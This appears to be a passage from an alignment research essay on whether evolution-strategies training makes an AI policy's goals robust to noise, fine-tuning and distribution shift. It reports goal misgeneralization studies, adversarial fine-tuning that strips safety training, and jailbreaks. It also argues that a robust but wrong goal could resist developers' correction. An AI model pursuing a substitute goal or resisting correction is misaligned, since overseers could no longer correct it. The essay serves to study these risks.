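A goal can be stable in several senses. A policy may keep the same goal when noise or rounding changes its parameters, when a developer trains it further, or when it meets situations unlike those in training. ES selects directly only for stability under parameter noise, and only to the extent that the training reward depends on the goal.

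### Evidence of a goal

A high training reward is weak evidence that a network has a particular goal, because networks with other goals can earn the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) instead look at a policy's behaviour in changed circumstances and compare two explanations for it. The policy may be an agent, which optimises some reward, or a device, which follows a rule without optimising anything. If the behaviour is more probable for an agent, they call the policy goal-directed and then ask which reward would best explain the behaviour.

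Suppose a maze has ten forks with two branches each, and a policy takes the branch towards the cheese at every fork. A random device would do this once in 1,024 attempts. An agent that follows its goal at 90% of forks would do it in 35% of attempts if its goal were the cheese. If the cheese is only one of eight equally likely goals, and agents with the other seven would almost never take this route, the probability that an agent takes it is about 4%, which is still about 45 times the probability for the random device.

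The answer depends on which devices and goals we consider. A device that had memorised the ten turns would take exactly the same route, so the test needs a new maze. If the cheese is always in the top right corner, we can't tell from the route whether the policy is heading for the cheese or the corner.

Experiments on language models usually measure something narrower than a goal, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. Developers want refusals to last, but a model could refuse because it follows a simple rule about certain words rather than because it has a goal.

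### When noise disturbs the parameters

The smoothed objective gives a direct argument for this kind of stability. If the noisy copies of a network earn nearly the full reward on average, and pursuing the goal is the only way to earn it, then most of the copies must still pursue the goal. The ES walkers that Lehman and colleagues tested kept most of their reward under noise of the size used in training, although ES was no more robust than PPO in the later Kinetix experiment.

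The argument applies only to behaviour that the reward measures. Suppose a game always places a coin at the right-hand end of the level. A noisy copy that heads for the end earns as much reward as one that heads for the coin, so the cloud can have a high average reward even if its members have different goals. Likewise, when ES trains a language model on maths problems alone, the objective does not reward the model for preserving its refusals.

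Some of this stability exists without ES. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the weights of popular open models. The models stayed as safe as before within a region the paper calls a safety basin, but safety fell suddenly outside it.

If a basin has a flat floor and a steep edge, ES does little to widen it once the edge lies outside the thin shell of perturbed copies. The copies all score about the same, however far beyond them the edge is.

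### When a developer trains the model further

Qiu and colleagues claim that the solutions ES finds are "less likely to be compromised in other follow-up fine-tuning tasks". They did not test this, but cite Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), whose study appeared in 2026 as *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*.

According to Chen and colleagues, pretraining creates a wide basin in which a model keeps its basic abilities, and fine-tuning creates smaller basins within it for skills such as maths, coding and safety. The model's parameters can move some distance in most directions without harming these abilities, but even a small move in the worst direction always harms them. Chen and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning preserves earlier abilities as long as it keeps the parameters inside the basin, while adversarial fine-tuning moves them in nearly the worst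 direction.

Gaussian smoothing also gives a provable limit on how much any fine-tuning can damage a model. The limit follows from the formula for the slope of the smoothed objective. In a given direction, the slope is 1/σ times the average of the reward multiplied by the noise in that direction. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, this average is greatest when the reward is 1 wherever the noise is positive and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The smoothed reward therefore can't fall by more than 0.4/σ per unit of distance the parameters move, in any direction.

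With σ = 0.001, the smoothed reward can fall by at most 400 per unit of distance the parameters move. To guarantee a loss of no more than 0.1, the parameters would have to stay within 0.00025 of their starting point, but GRPO moved a four-billion-parameter model a distance of 1.00 when training it on Countdown. The limit also holds for every network, however it was trained, though ES can add a higher smoothed reward to start from.

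The distances that Chen and colleagues report show the same problem:

| Change to the parameters | Length |
|---|---|
| Covered by the guarantee | 0.01 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 0.071 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.25 to 152 |
| Random noise that the model tolerated | About 251 |

Adversarial fine-tuning moved the parameters only 1/3,500 as far as the random noise did, yet it quickly degraded the model. All the fine-tuning moved the parameters further than the guarantee covers. The study that Qiu and colleagues cite is therefore also good evidence that a model can tolerate random noise but have very little resistance to a chosen change.

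Another experiment in the paper supports the claim better. Chen and colleagues pretrained a language model the size of GPT-2, small by current standards, on a smoothed loss. It forgot less during later fine-tuning and learned new tasks just as fast. They used backpropagation, so the benefit came from the smoothed objective rather than from ES. But pretraining covers a huge range of text, so smoothing its loss protects many abilities at once, whereas ES fine-tuning smooths the reward for only one or a few tasks.

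### How fine-tuning finds the sharp directions

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain why a model that tolerates random changes can still lose its safety training. They first work out what would happen if fine-tuning moved the parameters in a random direction. A move of length η would raise the loss on safe answers by about

η² · Tr(F) / (2d)

where d is the number of parameters and F is the Fisher matrix for those answers. The noise in an ES copy has length σ√d. Substituting this for η gives (σ²/2) · Tr(F), which has the same form as the trace term in the smoothed objective. So if the reward includes safety, ES selects for models that would survive this kind of fine-tuning.

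Fine-tuning, unlike noise, does not change weights at random. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety training, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect. Suppose safety depends on ten directions in parameter space, and the safety loss has a curvature of 1,000 along each. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 per parameter raises the safety loss by 0.005 on average. A fine-tuning update of length 1 raises it by 0.5 if 0.1% of the update's squared length lies in those ten directions.

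Fine-tuning can reach these directions even if it starts out perpendicular to them. Take two parameters, a and b, and the fine-tuning loss

L(a, b) = ab − a

At (0, 0), the slope along b is zero, so training at first moves only along a. As a grows, the term ab creates a slope along b, and after time t the parameters are near (t, −t²/2). If safety has a curvature of 100 along b, the damage is 0.00125 at t = 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, whereas random drift would only have doubled it.

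Springer and colleagues prove that damage grows at least this fast early in training if a few directions dominate the curvature of safety and the fine-tuning loss bends the path into them. The degradation they call inevitable is inevitable only under these conditions, and calculating the bending in a large model still takes too much compute.

The researchers estimated the sharp directions from 100 safe answers, then fine-tuned models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters on seven datasets. Every dataset made the models more harmful. When they trained all the parameters, the more damaging updates mostly overlapped more with the sharp directions. The pattern didn't hold for one dataset of ordinary instructions or for LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains thin matrices added to the model. The "seemingly benign" datasets also included bad medical advice and risky financial advice, so not all the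 damage came from harmless data.

*ASFT Anchoring Safety During LLM Fine Tuning Within Narrow Safety Basin* (2026) also concludes that the effect of a weight change on safety depends on its direction. It defines an alignment direction as the difference between the weights of a safe model and an unsafe one. Moving the weights along this direction largely preserved safety, while moving them perpendicular to it quickly destroyed safety. Almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, so this result is consistent with the safety basin of Peng and colleagues only if the weight changes in the two studies differed in length or in some other way.

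### Training for flatness can slow the damage

SAM trains against the small parameter changes that most increase the loss, rather than random ones as ES does, so it should resist later fine-tuning better. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) tested SAM on unlearning, in which developers train a model to lose dangerous knowledge. An attacker can often restore that knowledge with a little fine-tuning. Several methods of smoothing the loss made this harder, and SAM was especially effective. It also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training.

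Of the measured cases, this is the closest to the claim about ES, because developers made the solution flat before anyone tried to undo it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) instead applied an adaptive form of SAM during the later fine-tuning. Both SAM and LoRA greatly reduced the early loss of safety on small datasets but helped less by 5,000 examples. At that size the model's general knowledge also declined, which suggests ordinary forgetting as well as damage along a few sharp directions. Methods applied during fine-tuning also protect a model only if whoever fine-tunes it uses them.

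### When circumstances change

A policy can keep all its skills in a new situation and use them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then moved it to random places. The agents still crossed the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

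An agent sometimes hits the coin by accident, so a developer can't count every coin as a success. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels. The agent reached the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which reached it in 55.50%. The difference could have come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

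Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the learned goal by placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it wherever it was.

The agents that missed the coin had learned the wrong goal and kept pursuing it. Nothing had disturbed their parameters, so parameter robustness can't repair this failure after training. ES could help only by making the network more likely to learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues say the outcome depends mostly on the biases of the model and the training algorithm, and ES's tendency to find broad solutions is one such bias.

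### Two goals with equal reward

Suppose one network seeks the right-hand end of each level and another seeks the coin. Both earn a reward of 1 on every training level. The Hessian trace of the loss is 10,000 for the end-seeker and 100,000 for the coin-seeker. At σ = 0.002, the trace term lowers the end-seeker's smoothed reward by 0.02 and the coin-seeker's by 0.2, so ES favours the end-seeker.

The developer could try to correct this by moving some of the coins. Suppose the end-seeker misses 41% of the moved coins, about as many as the agent in *CoinRun*, while the coin-seeker misses none. The last column gives the share of levels that must have a moved coin before ES favours the coin-seeker:

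| σ | End-seeker's smoothed reward | Coin-seeker's smoothed reward | Levels with moved coins needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 44% |
| 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 11% |
| 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 0.998 | 0.4% |

At σ = 0.002, moving the coin in 2% of levels would lower the end-seeker's reward by only 0.008, far less than its advantage of 0.18. A strong preference for robust parameters can therefore outweigh the reward's evidence about the intended goal.

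If we swap the two traces, ES favours the coin-seeker by the same amount, because the calculation uses only rewards and curvatures, not what the developer intended. The comparison also assumes that ES can reach both solutions. Part of any difference in trace could come from the scale of the weights rather than the goals.

Nobody has measured whether intended goals tend to be broader than unintended ones, but there is some reason to worry that intended goals are narrower. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal that are easier to learn and often rely on simpler features. For example, "go right" is simpler than "find the coin". If simpler behaviour also survives more noise, ES would favour the substitute. But that is a guess, and a task could just as well have a simple intended goal and a complicated substitute.

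### A robust goal may be the wrong one

If parameter robustness protects a wanted goal from disturbance, it would protect an unwanted one too. If ES settled on the end-seeker, rounding its weights or training it on another game would be less likely to change its goal, and a developer might find that goal harder to correct.

Parameter robustness could make a goal harder to correct by widening the margins between choices. A policy tolerates more noise in its parameters when its preferred action has a larger lead over the alternatives. With two possible actions, the policy samples the other action about once in 8 attempts if the lead is 2 logits, but only about once in 22,000 if the lead is 10. Policy gradient methods can reward only the actions they sample, so they might take a very long time to find the correction. Training on demonstrations of the right action avoids this delay, because the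 gradient of the usual loss is steepest when the model gives that action almost no chance.

The results on unlearning fit this symmetry. Resistance to relearning is useful when the lost knowledge was dangerous, but it would be a nuisance if the developer had removed the knowledge by mistake. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues found in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuned models keep the shape of their loss landscape for harmful content. They suggest that fine-tuning has not erased safety behaviour, which is encouraging for anyone trying to restore it. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning that seems to remove an unwanted goal might leave much of it in place.

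If ES mainly protects goals against random noise, it gives them little resistance to deliberate training. A developer could then still correct an unwanted goal, but an attacker could remove a wanted one just as easily. This may suit a developer with sole control of the weights, since goals would survive accidental changes such as rounding errors but remain correctable. It is much less attractive for openly released weights.

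Robust solutions may not be harder to retrain. Chen and colleagues' smoothed model learned new tasks at the usual speed, although a model can learn a new task without giving up an old goal. Lehman and colleagues discuss a similar question in terms of evolvability, the capacity to produce useful variation that later generations inherit. They expect the relationship between evolvability and the robustness that ES favours to depend on the task.

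### Drift from one goal to another

Drift could undo some of the stability that smoothing provides. Suppose a policy has one number for its attraction to the coin and another for its attraction to the right-hand end, and follows whichever attraction is larger. While the coin is at the right-hand end, changing these numbers has no effect on the reward, so under ES they drift at random.

With the settings Schweighofer and colleagues used for 500 updates, each number would drift by about 0.002, and the difference between them by about 0.0029. If the coin started with a lead of 0.003, the policy would become an end-seeker in about 15% of runs, with no change in training reward. A population of 256 instead of 30 would reduce this to about 0.1%.

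In a real network, many parameters would affect the choice, and some of them would also affect the reward. But ES drifts most freely in directions that don't affect the reward, and those directions may determine what a policy does when circumstances change. Larger populations and anchoring should reduce this drift too, though anchoring would preserve whatever goal the model had at the start.

### An experiment with coins

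Experiments have measured how well ES networks keep their reward under noise, how random noise affects safety in models trained by other methods, and how smoothing or SAM affects later fine-tuning. The claims that ES makes goals more stable, or makes an unwanted goal harder to correct, are inferences from these results. CoinRun would be a good place to test them because an experimenter can see which goal an agent follows.

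The experimenter would train agents on two sets of levels, one with the coin always at the end and one with the coin in random places. This should produce both end-seekers and coin-seekers. Each set would need several training methods:

- PPO without parameter noise
- PPO with Gaussian noise added to the parameters, which smooths the reward with less drift
- ES with several values of σ, each with a small and a large population

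The comparison should include only agents that earn equal rewards on levels with the coin at the end. The experimenter would add noise to the parameters of the end-seekers and the coin-seekers, and measure which lose more reward on those levels. These measurements would replace the invented traces in the example and show which goal ES should favour at each σ.

Next, the experimenter would move the coins and count how often agents run past a coin they could have reached, both with and without noise in their parameters. An agent that keeps its training reward under noise but changes its target would show that reward can be robust without the goal being robust. If drift matters, the goals of ES agents trained with small populations should vary more across random seeds than those of agents trained with large populations.

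Finally, PPO would retrain every agent towards the opposite goal. End-seekers would earn reward only for coins, and coin-seekers only for reaching the end. The experiment would measure how many updates it takes for an agent to change its target, and how far its parameters move in the process. If smoothing makes goals resist further training, both numbers should rise with σ for both kinds of agent. If they rise only for coin-seekers, the symmetry argument is wrong. If neither rises, ES protects goals from noise in the parameters but not from retraining by a developer or an attacker.

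An experimenter could run a language-model version by training one copy of a model with ES and another with GRPO, using a reward that includes refusing harmful requests. Once both copies refused equally often, the experimenter would fine-tune them on the same harmless data and track their refusals. Repeating this with a second pair, trained to refuse harmless requests as well, would show whether an unwanted habit is as hard to remove as a wanted one.
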